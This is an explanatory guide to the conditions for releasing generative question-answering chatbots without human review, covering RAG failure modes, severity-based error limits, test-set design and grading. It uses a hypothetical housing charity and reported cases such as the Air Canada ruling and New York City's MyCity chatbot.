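# Conditions for Deploying Generative Question Answering Without Human Review

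## What unsupervised question answering is and how it goes wrong

Generative question answering uses a large language model, a program that learned to write by predicting text, to answer questions people ask in their own words. Companies use it for customers, public bodies for citizens, and employers for staff. It is unsupervised when answers reach the asker without a person checking them first. (This is unrelated to "unsupervised learning", a way of training models.) The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced one such live system, GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about UK government guidance in a phone app.

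Other organisations have a person check the answers, in one of two ways. An employee may approve, correct or reject each draft before it goes out. Or the answer may go to a trained employee, such as a phone agent, who reads it before acting on it or passing it on. *Introducing Caddy* describes an assistant for advice workers that uses both methods, with a supervisor approving each response before the adviser sees it. Either way, somebody who knows the subject has a chance to catch a wrong answer.

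A notice telling users to check the links does not replace a human reviewer. The "Human review" entry in *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, the Government Digital Service's official record of the GOV.UK Chat pilot, describes users looking at the source pages themselves. Those checks are useful, but users who did not know the answer may not spot a mistake in it.

An organisation that removes the reviewer therefore needs other safeguards. Four conditions cover most of the reviewer's job: tested answer quality across the questions people actually ask, a source for every claim, refusal when the evidence is weak, and a working way to reach a person. Each catches different failures, which are easiest to see by following one question through a system.

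### One question, step by step

A hypothetical charity gives housing advice in England through a chat window. In autumn 2026 a tenant types, "My landlord says I have to be out in two months and hasn't given a reason. Do I have to go?"

The right answer depends on who is asking. According to the government's *Renters' Rights Act overview for tenants*, private landlords have not been able to use "no fault" section 21 evictions since 1 May 2026. They must give a legal reason and usually four months' notice, though some reasons allow less. Different rules apply to lodgers, students in halls, and people who rent from a council or housing association. Some court cases that began before May can also continue. So the system should tell a private tenant that the notice is probably not valid, name the exceptions, and suggest talking to an adviser before doing anything.

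The charity's system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first fetches passages from a document collection and a model then writes an answer from them. The typical problem with the collection is an outdated document. If a 2024 leaflet on section 21 is still there, the tenant may get the answer that two months' notice is enough, with an accurate link to the leaflet. That answer is wrong even though it is grounded, meaning that the retrieved passages support it.

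Next the system cuts each document into passages short enough to search, which engineers call chunks. GOV.UK Chat's pilot version held about 700,000 of them, from roughly 100,000 pages. A cut in the wrong place can separate a rule from the words that limit it. In the government's overview, the line about lodgers is near the top and the four-month rule is much further down, so a passage containing the rule may not show that it excludes lodgers. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, from its own test system. Someone asks why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, but the passage with the answer refers only to "the country", so the search misses it. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), preparing the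 documents with the smallest passages tested made 23 of 500 questions unanswerable, whatever the later steps did.

Next, the system retrieves passages. It turns the question and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Many systems then use a second model to put the best results first and drop the rest. Retrieval typically fails by missing a relevant passage. The tenant wrote "be out", but the guidance uses the phrase "grounds for possession", so the search may return pages about deposits and moving day instead. Two-part questions are also risky. Leung and colleagues give an example of a question about two companies where all the top passages concerned only one. Without the key passage, the model may give half an answer, invent the rest, or decline a question whose answer is in the collection.

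The model then writes an answer made up of claims. A claim is the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself, and even three sentences may contain six or seven. The model may add an unsupported claim, for example that the tenant can get compensation, when no retrieved passage mentions any. It may also leave out an exception, so that a lodger reads a confident account of rights that lodgers do not have. *Can you trust AI?*, by the British consumer group Which?, reports that several chatbots in the group's tests overlooked differences between providers when asked about customers' rights if broadband is slower than promised. Such omissions are hard to spot because every sentence in the answer may be true.

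The model may also guess when it should refuse. When asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, the system that Leung and colleagues built replied that the company had raised nothing, although the passages did not mention fundraising. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with questions built from the UK government's website and found that the models seldom declined to answer.

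The system also attaches citations, which may not support its claims. A link can lead to a real page on the right topic that does not contain the statement. Counting links does not detect this problem. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models on news questions. In its citation analysis, Gemini 3 Pro cited least often but ranked third for accuracy, while GPT-5 ranked second for citation frequency and fifth for accuracy. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship between citation frequency and accuracy, but they show that a model that cites more often can be less accurate.

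The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two layers of safety filters, one that blocks inappropriate questions before the model answers and one that validates the response afterwards. These filters matter for abuse, personal data and tone, but a polite answer with the wrong notice period can pass them. An over-strict filter may also block a question from a tenant who mentions a violent landlord.

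The system either answers the question, refuses it by saying that it cannot answer from its evidence, or escalates it by passing the question and its context to a person who can resolve it. Refusing a question that the available evidence does answer is over-refusal. Escalation typically fails at the handover. The tenant may be sent to a phone line that closed at five, or a form may reach an adviser without the conversation, so that the tenant has to start again.

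The table matches each failure to the condition that should catch it, and to a check that can miss it.

| Failure | Condition that should catch it | Check that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated document | Tested answer quality | A source check, since the old page does support the claim |
| Missed passage | Tested answer quality; refusal when the remaining evidence is thin | A source check, since it covers only what the answer contains |
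| Unsupported claim | A source for every claim | A filter for tone and safety |
| Omitted exception | Tested answer quality, against a complete model answer | A source check, since every sentence may be true |
| Citation that does not support its claim | A source for every claim | A count of links |
| Guess instead of refusal | Refusal when the evidence is thin | A test made up only of answerable questions |
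| Handover that leads nowhere | A working route to a person | Any measure of answer accuracy |

How often each failure occurs depends heavily on the system. Leung and colleagues tested their system on 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine and got 832 wrong answers. Their automatic classifier attributed 29% of these to the splitting of documents, 31% to retrieval, 7% to re-ranking and 33% to the writing step. Pure fabrication, which is what people usually mean by AI errors, accounted for only 34 of the 832.

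The classifier agreed with human annotators about which step caused an error only 58% of the time, but the annotators attributed an even larger share of errors to the early steps. Of the 377 errors they confirmed by hand, 284, or three quarters, began before the model started writing. When the team changed how it split the documents and passed more passages to the model, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, and most of the remaining errors came from the writing step. A better model alone would have left many of the original errors in place.

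I would not carry these proportions over to a charity, though.

Leung and colleagues excluded faults in the documents themselves, so their figures do not count errors caused by outdated leaflets. The classifier found no splitting errors on a second dataset, whose passages people had prepared by hand.

### What changes when nobody checks

The charity receives 10,000 questions a month. Its system answers 8,000 and passes 2,000 to advisers, so its answer rate, the share of questions it answers itself, is 80%. The error rate among answered questions is 4%, or 320 wrong answers a month, which is ten or eleven a day. Dividing 320 by all 10,000 questions would give 3.2%, but this calculation makes a system that passes on many questions look more accurate than it is.

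If advisers read every draft and caught three in four of the wrong answers, 80 wrong answers a month would go out instead of 320. At three minutes a draft, the reading would take 400 hours a month, or between two and three full-time jobs, which is why charities and companies are tempted to stop reviewing drafts.

As well as stopping individual wrong answers, a reviewer can help remove their cause. An adviser who traces a third bad draft to the old section 21 leaflet will probably get someone to delete it. Without the adviser, the leaflet can keep misleading every tenant who asks a similar question, and the charity may not find out. Majithia and colleagues describe the harm from wrong answers about public services as "likely invisible". A tenant who moves out unnecessarily may never learn that the answer was wrong, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that the answers are accurate.

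New York City's chatbot for business owners shows how long this can last. The city released it in autumn 2023, and reporters who tested it in 2024 found, among other things, that it suggested landlords could turn away tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. The city added disclaimers and improved some answers, but didn't take the chatbot down until early 2026, as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports.

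People who ask the questions mostly do not check the answers themselves. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on references less than a quarter of the time on every platform, and stayed satisfied even where the references were less accurate. The usual signs of a good answer also mislead them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) found that longer explanations made users more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

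Showing sources helps somewhat. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a model's responses, some of them wrong. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources made them rely less on the wrong answers and more on the right ones.

Advice seems no easier to judge than facts. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants rated AI answers that physicians had marked as inaccurate about as highly as doctors' answers. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) found that lay people who did not know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on a model's than on a lawyer's, although the study did not test whether either was correct. Bouzekrai (2026), in *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT.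 We Need to Talk*, describes a client who came to a university housing clinic with nine legal grounds and a clear, confident case that showed signs of AI use. The clinic discovered only while working through it that some of the advice was incomplete and some was subtly wrong.

People can sometimes recognize wrong answers, however. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 pieces of chatbot medical advice, five of them inaccurate, and found that accuracy was the strongest predictor of trust. Depending on the scenario, 11% to 36% rated the inaccurate advice as accurate, and 24% to 58% either rated it as accurate or were neutral. The survey asked participants directly whether the advice was accurate, which gave them an advantage over the charity's tenants.

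Many chatbot users also consult other sources. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a UK survey in which 233 of 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute had used a chatbot for help. Only 6% of those 233 relied on the chatbot alone, and the average user drew on 3.7 sources. Some of the charity's 320 wrong answers would presumably be noticed when a friend or another adviser says something different. The number is unknown, and JUSTICE leaves it to later research to find out whether people act on what the chatbot told them.

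## Setting the required levels

Before it tests anything, the housing charity has to set the required level, which is the result a measure must reach before release. A percentage on its own is a poor starting point, because 4% sounds small even when it means 320 wrong answers a month. It is easier to start with the harm the charity could accept and work back to the percentage.

### From tolerable harm to a percentage

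The charity's figure of 320 wrong answers a month is 10,000 questions multiplied by an answer rate of 0.80 and an error rate of 0.04. Most of these answers will do little damage. Suppose 5% are serious, meaning a tenant who followed the answer could lose a home, miss a court deadline or lose money for good. That makes 16 serious errors a month.

The charity's trustees decide that they could tolerate two serious errors in 8,000 answers, which is 0.025%, or one in 4,000. The system currently makes 16 in 8,000, or 0.2%, which is eight times the limit. If serious errors stay at 5% of all errors, the overall error rate has to fall from 4% to 0.5%.

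The required level also depends on volume. If the service grew to 24,000 answers a month, a limit of two serious errors would mean a rate of about 0.008%. The trustees might reasonably accept more errors in exchange for helping three times as many people, but they should decide that when the volume changes, because at the same error rate the number of serious errors would triple without anyone having agreed to it.

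This calculation assumes that every tenant acts on the answer. The charity does not know how many would find out elsewhere that the answer is wrong before acting on it, so it should not lower the count to allow for them.

### Why one average is not enough

Suppose the charity is choosing between two systems. The first gets 240 of its 8,000 answers wrong (3%), and 24 of those errors are serious. The second gets 400 wrong (5%), but only two of those errors are serious. A requirement of 96% accuracy would admit the first system and reject the second, although the first would do far more damage.

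The charity therefore needs a separate level for each class of severity. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists factors that make an error more severe. They include possible harm to health, safety or life opportunities, use by vulnerable people, and exposure to the public. An error may also harm someone other than the user, such as the lodger of a landlord who asked the question.

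For the charity, the classes might look like this, with every rate calculated on 8,000 answers a month.

| Severity | Example of a wrong answer | Errors now | Errors tolerated | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Telling a tenant to leave on an invalid notice | 16 | 2 | At most 0.025% |
| Moderate | Naming the wrong form, which costs a few weeks | 64 | 40 | At most 0.5% |
| Minor | Giving the wrong opening hours | 240 | 160 | At most 2% |

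Topics need separate levels too, because serious errors tend to cluster by topic. Suppose that 800 of the 8,000 answers concern eviction and contain 12 of the 16 serious errors. The serious-error rate is then 1.5% for eviction and about 0.06% for everything else, compared with 0.2% overall.

With figures like these, the charity could exclude eviction from the start and send those questions straight to advisers. The system would then give 7,200 answers with four serious errors in total, and would need to halve that number to reach the limit of two, instead of cutting serious errors by seven eighths. However, the answer rate would fall from 80% to 72%, and advisers, who already handle 2,000 questions a month, would receive 800 more. If they cannot take that many, the tenants with the most urgent problems will have to wait.

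A topic filter can also miss questions it should exclude, such as one about eviction that never uses the word "eviction". If the filter missed 5% of the 800 questions, the system would still answer 40 of them. At the old rate of 1.5%, those answers would add 0.6 serious errors a month, almost a third of what the trustees allow. The charity therefore has to test the filter as well as the answers.

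Some failures, such as a reply that sends a tenant back to a violent partner, are too serious for a monthly allowance. For severe or irreversible harms, IMDA recommends "hard gates", under which a single test failure blocks release. A pass shows that the developers have fixed the cases they know about, but IMDA acknowledges that the system may still fail on a case nobody thought to test.

Organisations often discover which topics to exclude only after something has gone wrong. Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026) reports that a Toronto dealership's chatbot mistakenly offered to buy back a customer's car for the balance of the loan. The dealership honoured the offer after media attention, then allowed only staff to make such deals. It would have identified this risk before launch if it had listed the answers that would commit it to paying money.

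### What to compare the system with

The charity needs a baseline to judge whether two serious errors a month is too many, because that rate may be a great improvement on what tenants get now. IMDA suggests several baselines, including earlier versions of the same system and similar products on the market. Where a system takes over work that people did, IMDA considers it reasonable to expect it to do that work at least as well as people.

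Few organisations know how accurate their staff are, but auditors have measured this at Canada's tax agency. For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada made 167 calls between February and May 2025 and asked general tax questions. Agents gave accurate answers to 17% of the questions on individual taxes, 56% of those on benefits and 54% of those on business taxes. They gave complete answers to 33% of the questions on benefits and 31% of those on business taxes.

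The agency's own reviews produced very different results. The Canada Revenue Agency reported 94% accuracy across more than 130,000 reviewed calls in its briefing for Parliament's public accounts committee, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), and called the auditors' sample small. It added that about 80% of its calls concern a caller's own account. Agents do much better on those calls. In a sample of recorded calls, the auditors found 93% accuracy on account questions about individual taxes and 50% on general ones.

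Only the general questions allow a fair comparison with a chatbot that cannot open anyone's account. On those questions, the human figure for individual taxes is 17% or 50%, depending on whether the auditors or the callers chose the questions. The agency's internal scores are less reliable because its evaluators missed gaps in the answers. They rated every business-tax call in one sample accurate and complete, but the auditors judged only half of the same calls complete.

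A baseline this low is easy to beat. The agency reported about 90% accuracy in pre-release tests of its generative chatbot, but could not say how many live questions the chatbot had answered correctly (Nardi, 2025, *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*). That 90% should not be compared with the agents' 17%, because the two groups of questions were different. The auditors put the same six questions to the agency's older, rule-based chatbot, which got two right, and to publicly available AI tools, which got five, but six questions are far too few to set a level by.

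Inaccurate answers from human staff are also a weak reason to automate. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) quotes specialists who consider the move to AI risky when the agency's own staff struggle to give accurate information. One practical reason is that a chatbot passes its hardest questions to those same staff. If they are usually wrong about individual taxes, a taxpayer whose question the chatbot refuses and hands over will probably still get a wrong answer.

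A system that matches the human error rate will still make more errors if it answers more questions. If the charity's advisers answered 3,000 questions a month and got 4% wrong, they made 120 errors a month. A system that answers 8,000 a month with the same error rate makes 320. More tenants get help, but more are also misled, which is why the trustees set their limit as a number of errors.

The existing search page is another possible baseline, and the charity can measure it cheaply. It could give 100 volunteers realistic questions, let them use only the website, and mark their conclusions. Perhaps 30 would find nothing and six would reach a wrong conclusion. Of 100 people who ask the chatbot, 80 get an answer and about three get a wrong one. In this comparison, the chatbot's errors should be divided by everyone who asked, because the website's figure also includes the people who found nothing.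 The charity should still compare serious errors separately, because someone reading the whole guidance page may notice that the rule excludes lodgers, a detail missing from a three-sentence answer.

For many people the alternative is no service at all. The Canadian agency received 32.2 million calls in 2024–25, and its agents answered 10.4 million. Callers who reached an agent waited 31 minutes on average. The system sent another 8.6 million calls to automated menus with no option of speaking to anyone. Many of these were repeat attempts, so fewer people went without help than there were unanswered calls.

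The lack of any other service justifies looser required levels mainly for minor questions. Someone who cannot reach another service clearly gains from a chatbot that is usually right about opening hours or forms. The argument is much weaker for serious questions, where a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. A tenant who is told that an invalid notice is valid may move out, when without a reply they might have stayed and kept looking for help. Getting no reply can also cause harm, for instance when a court deadline passes.

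### What courts and official guidance require

Courts have begun to decide who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes, though none of the rulings below sets an acceptable error rate. An early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page that said customers could not apply after travelling.

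Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, disagreed. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

The legal standard in the Air Canada case was reasonable care to ensure that statements are accurate and not misleading. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A company with written levels and test results would at least have evidence of care, although the tribunal did not decide whether that would be enough.

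*Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) describes a judgment of 12 May 2026 in which the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, Germany, ordered a cosmetic surgery clinic to stop making false statements about its two managing directors. The clinic's chatbot had called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, titles they did not hold. The clinic's website had never made that claim. According to the judgment, it advertised only that some present and former employees were specialists. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the suit and has published the judgment.

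The Hamm judges held that the clinic was responsible even if its developers had given the chatbot only accurate data. Under this reading of German unfair competition law, careful testing reduces violations but does not excuse those that remain. The judgment may not stand. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists it as not final as of June 2026, with leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

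Another German court ruled against Google in June 2026 over the AI summaries in its search results. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. The order was a temporary injunction over false claims that two publishers had cheated customers (*Google found responsible for AI generated search results*), so the people harmed were the publishers rather than the users asking the questions.

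DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Canadian and Hamm decisions as early signs that judges will apply the same liability standards to chatbots as to ordinary web pages. If so, an operator gets little protection from telling users to verify the answer or from linking to the correct page.

Legislation and official guidance mostly concern process. Eckert notes that the EU AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are communicating with an AI from 2 August 2026. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy from systems it classes as high-risk, but it gives no percentage.

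In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people, so a chatbot that only gives general information may not qualify. The UK government's AI Playbook (February 2025) calls for meaningful human control at the right stages, and for thorough testing where nobody can review responses in real time. The generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (July 2024) treats confident false statements as a risk to measure and manage. None of the three documents sets an accuracy figure for answers.

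In its guidance, Singapore's IMDA rejects a universal baseline and leaves each organisation to set its own levels before testing. It does recommend zero test failures for illegal content and for high-stakes topics such as self-harm. It also describes Litmus, a testing service for the country's government agencies, which by default requires 95% of responses to be safe.

Litmus uses 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing replies. An agency that ran all of them could get 80 bad responses and still meet the 95% default, although a single failure on a high-stakes question would require investigation. Since most users are not trying to provoke the system, a 95% score does not mean that one real user in 20 gets a bad reply. The charity also could not use the 95% default as a standard for factual accuracy.

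### Whether the levels are arbitrary

No law or formula sets the limit, so the trustees have to choose it, and a critic may ask why they chose two serious errors and not three. The exact choice often matters little, because it changes the outcome only when a result falls between the limits being compared. For example, a limit of four would double the permitted rate to 0.05%, but the present system, at 0.2%, would fail under either limit.

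The classification of errors is more open to dispute. If a second reviewer moved 12 of the 240 minor errors into the serious class, the monthly total would rise from 16 to 28. The charity can limit such disagreements by writing down examples for each class before the test and having two people classify the errors independently, though some cases will still be borderline.

An organisation that releases a system accepts some rate of harm, even if nobody writes it down. Writing the level down makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result. IMDA does allow organisations to relax a level after testing if they can justify it, for example because they have added another safeguard. The charity should record any such change and the reason for it, so that the trustees can judge whether the reason led to the change or was found afterwards to excuse it.

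New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners shows what can happen without a written required level. *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (The Markup, 2024) reports that Kevin Kim, the city's small business commissioner, said while discussing the Air Canada case that the city could not lose that kind of trust "even one time". Taken literally, that means a required level of zero serious errors.

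The chatbot fell far short of that standard. In the reporters' 2024 tests, it also suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems but kept the service running, so in practice the city tolerated far more than zero errors.

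The city's technology office later told auditors that the chatbot was consistently over 95% accurate. In the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the auditors objected that the office had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded instead of the number of questions people had asked. When they divided by questions asked, accuracy for August 2025 was between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office had also left out responses that it classed as having "room for improvement".

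The two sides disagreed about user feedback for a similar reason. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but left only 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The office divided the negative ratings by all responses and reported about 2% negative feedback, while the auditors divided them by the number of ratings and got 71%. Neither figure is a good estimate of the share of users who were unhappy, because the few who left a rating may differ from everyone else.

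Even if the 95% figure had been correct, it would have been a poor measure of harm. About 110 answers in those two months would still have been wrong, and the figure would not have distinguished errors about rubbish collection from errors about workers' wages. The answers were also unstable, which the average did not measure. When the auditors asked the same question about business waste twice, the chatbot first said it had no information and then gave a detailed reply. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response.

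Officials told the auditors they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing, even after two years of public use. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The Markup reports that the city took it down soon afterwards, with a notice on its page that the beta test had ended.

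## Testing answer quality across the questions people ask

The charity can use a test to judge whether its system meets the required levels only if the test questions resemble the ones tenants ask. A system can do very well on 500 questions about deposits and still give poor answers to most people who face eviction. Test coverage is how fully the test questions represent the topics, wordings, users and risks of real use.

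### Building the test set

The best source of questions is what people have already asked. The charity removes names and addresses from its chat logs, emails and advisers' call notes, then draws 600 questions at random from a full year, because students ask about halls in September and people complain about heating in winter. Staff keep the earlier conversation with any follow-up question, such as "What if I'm a lodger?" They also leave spelling mistakes uncorrected and keep confused questions, since the live system will receive those too.

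Logs leave out people who gave up on hold or cannot write in English, so the charity asks community groups and drop-in advisers what questions they hear. An organisation without logs can start from search terms. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes a test in which researchers prompted chatbots with the exact wording of Google's autocomplete suggestions. This method captures common wording, but a short search phrase rarely includes the personal details that determine the answer to a housing question.

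Two advisers then label each question by topic, wording, language, user group and risk. The wording labels cover fragments, misspellings and false assumptions ("he can evict me because there's no contract"). User groups include private tenants, lodgers, students and people asking for a relative. The risk label is one of the charity's three severity classes, chosen by what could happen if the answer were wrong.

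A random sample will contain very few of the most dangerous questions. Suppose one question in 500 comes from someone whose partner or landlord is violent. That is 20 people a month, but a sample of 600 would contain about one such question on average and has a 30% chance of containing none. The charity therefore deliberately adds 30 such questions, some from old case files and some written by advisers, and reports their results separately from the average.

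Election researchers have also sampled by risk. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put 400 prompts to each of six models. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which published the study, chose ten US states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were the subject of lawsuits. Errors are more likely there because old and new rules are both in circulation. For the charity, the equivalent is questions about anything the Renters' Rights Act changed in May 2026.

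Next, subject experts write the reference answers before anyone sees the system's output. For each question, one adviser lists the facts that an acceptable answer must contain, with the source page and the date of the check, and a second adviser reviews the list. Where they disagree, the right answer often depends on something the asker has not mentioned. When it does, the reference should accept either an answer that covers each case or a clarifying question. In an example from the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, Qwen3-32B did neither. It told a small charity to follow the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines both the return it must file and the due date.

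Writing the reference answer as a list of facts also makes grading fairer. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* describes an internal government chatbot for which expert economists wrote about 60 questions, with model answers and sources. A full automated run cost around £2, so the developers could quickly see the effect of a new prompt. However, the automatic scoring often marked good answers as bad, apparently because the chatbot wrote much more than the economists had. A grader who looks for each required fact is less likely to penalise length. Sixty questions are useful for comparing prompts but far too few to prove a low error rate.

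Finally, the charity divides the questions into two sets. Developers can study the first as often as they like, but they do not see the second, the held-out test set, which the charity uses only for the release decision. Developers who fix every failure they see will raise the score on those questions, but may not improve the answers to others.

### How a good average hides a failing topic

The charity draws more questions from the logs until it has 200 graded answers on each topic. Otherwise, only about a tenth of the sample would be about eviction.

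| Topic | Answers a month | Test answers | Wrong in test | Error rate | Expected wrong answers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits and fees | 2,400 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 48 |
| Repairs | 2,000 | 200 | 6 | 3% | 60 |
| Rent increases | 1,600 | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 56 |
| Forms and opening hours | 1,200 | 200 | 6 | 3% | 36 |
| Eviction | 800 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 120 |
| All topics | 8,000 | 1,000 | 53 | 4% (weighted) | 320 |

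About one in seven answers about eviction is wrong, compared with 4% of answers overall. Eviction questions make up a tenth of the volume but account for 120 of the 320 wrong answers. A report to the trustees could truthfully say that 96% of answers are right and leave this out.

The 4% is a weighted figure. Dividing the 53 wrong answers by 1,000 gives 5.3%, which is too high because the test deliberately contains a larger share of eviction questions than real use does. The charity corrects for this by multiplying each topic's error rate by its monthly volume, adding up the results and dividing by 8,000.

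The error rate for a topic can likewise hide a much higher rate for one group of people. Suppose 20 of the 200 eviction questions came from lodgers and the system got 12 of them wrong. The error rate would be 60% for lodgers and 10% for everyone else. Twenty questions are too few to estimate the lodgers' error rate precisely, but enough for the charity to see where to test next.

The test should also report results by language. In the election test that Gardner describes, 32% of responses to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers were in Spanish. The Spanish part covered just four questions in three states, so the gap may differ in size elsewhere, but an English-only test would have missed it. If the charity has no test questions in Polish or Bengali,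 its results should list those languages as untested.

### Grading an answer

"Is this a good answer?" is too vague a question for graders, who will disagree about it. The charity asks about six criteria instead.

| Criterion | What the grader checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Every claim is true | The answer gives the wrong notice period |
| Complete | The answer contains every fact this asker needs | It leaves out the exception for lodgers |
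| Grounded | The retrieved passages support every claim | It promises compensation that no passage mentions |
| Relevant | The answer addresses the question | It explains deposits to someone facing eviction |
| Current | The answer is right on the day of the question | It gives the section 21 rules from before May 2026 |
| Consistent | Repeats and rewordings produce the same advice | The notice is valid on Tuesday and invalid on Wednesday |

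For its error rate, the charity counts an answer as wrong if it contains a false or outdated claim or omits a required fact. It reports the other criteria separately. Averaging the six marks would be a mistake, because an answer that gave last year's eviction rule but passed everything else would score 83%.

The choice of criteria can matter more than the choice of system. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study in which the company Forum AI tested four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on at least one of accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Quoting only the second figure would suggest that almost every answer was false.

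Answers can also improve on one criterion without improving on another. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared a system of five cooperating AI agents with basic RAG, using 100 expert-reviewed questions about Korean regional policy. On answerable questions, the five-agent system scored 0.226 points higher for completeness on a scale from 0 to 2. Its correctness score was 0.060 points higher under one grading method (95% interval −0.080 to +0.200) and 0.010 points lower under another. When a different model wrote the answers, its correctness score was 0.118 points lower. A single quality score could have shown an improvement even though the answers were not reliably more correct.

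### When every sentence is true and the answer is wrong

A lodger writes to the charity: "I rent a room in my landlady's house. She wants me out by the end of the month and won't say why. Can she do that?" The system replies with the general rule that private landlords in England must give a legal reason and usually four months' notice.

A grader who checks the answer claim by claim finds nothing false. The government's overview supports every claim, the information is current, and the answer is about eviction. It scores 100% on a measure that counts true claims.

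The lodger will nonetheless conclude that the landlady cannot make them leave, although different rules apply to lodgers. They may stop looking for a room and have nowhere to go at the end of the month. The answer left out the required fact that the four-month rule does not protect them, so the grader should mark the answer incomplete and count it as a serious error.

The same reply would do much less harm to an ordinary private tenant, so graders need a reference answer for each type of person who might ask each question. Comparing the reply with the whole government page would not help much, because the page supports both the general rule and the exception.

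Some omissions are easier to catch because they make a claim false. When Which? asked about cancelled and delayed flights, Copilot replied that passengers are always entitled to a full refund. A claim-by-claim check would find this error because the word "always" makes the claim false, but the lodger's answer contains no such word.

### What public benchmarks and synthetic questions miss

A public benchmark is a ready-made set of questions and answers for comparing models. The one closest to the charity's needs is CitizenQuery-UK, which Majithia and colleagues at the Open Data Institute built from the UK government's website. They collected 2,781 pages and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write nine question-and-answer pairs for each page. After cleaning, 22,066 pairs remained, across 16 broad subjects such as benefits and childcare. Each question has an invented asker with an age group,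 education level, income and region. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs twice.

To score a model, another language model splits its answer into claims and checks each one against the facts in the expected answer. Precision is the number of supported claims divided by all the claims in the answer. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts expected, up to a maximum of 1. The final score, called F1@K, combines the two:

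F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer has eight facts, and a model makes 12 claims, six of them supported. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75 and F1@K is 0.6. The other six claims may still be true, because the method counts any claim absent from the expected answer as unsupported. An F1@K of 0.87 therefore does not mean that 87% of answers are right.

The score can also miss the lodger's problem. Recall depends on how many claims are supported, not on which expected facts they cover. An answer whose five claims drew on only four of the five expected facts would get full marks, even if the missing fact was the exception. Human checkers rarely found overlapping claims, so this may not happen often.

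Average scores for the 11 models ran from 0.75 to 0.87 when the prompt contained no examples. These averages include some very poor answers. ChatGPT 5.2, tested on 500 questions, had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81. The published spread implies that about three quarters of its answers scored at least 0.86, while the worst quarter averaged less than 0.5. Majithia and colleagues call this a "long tail" and consider it a significant barrier to trust.

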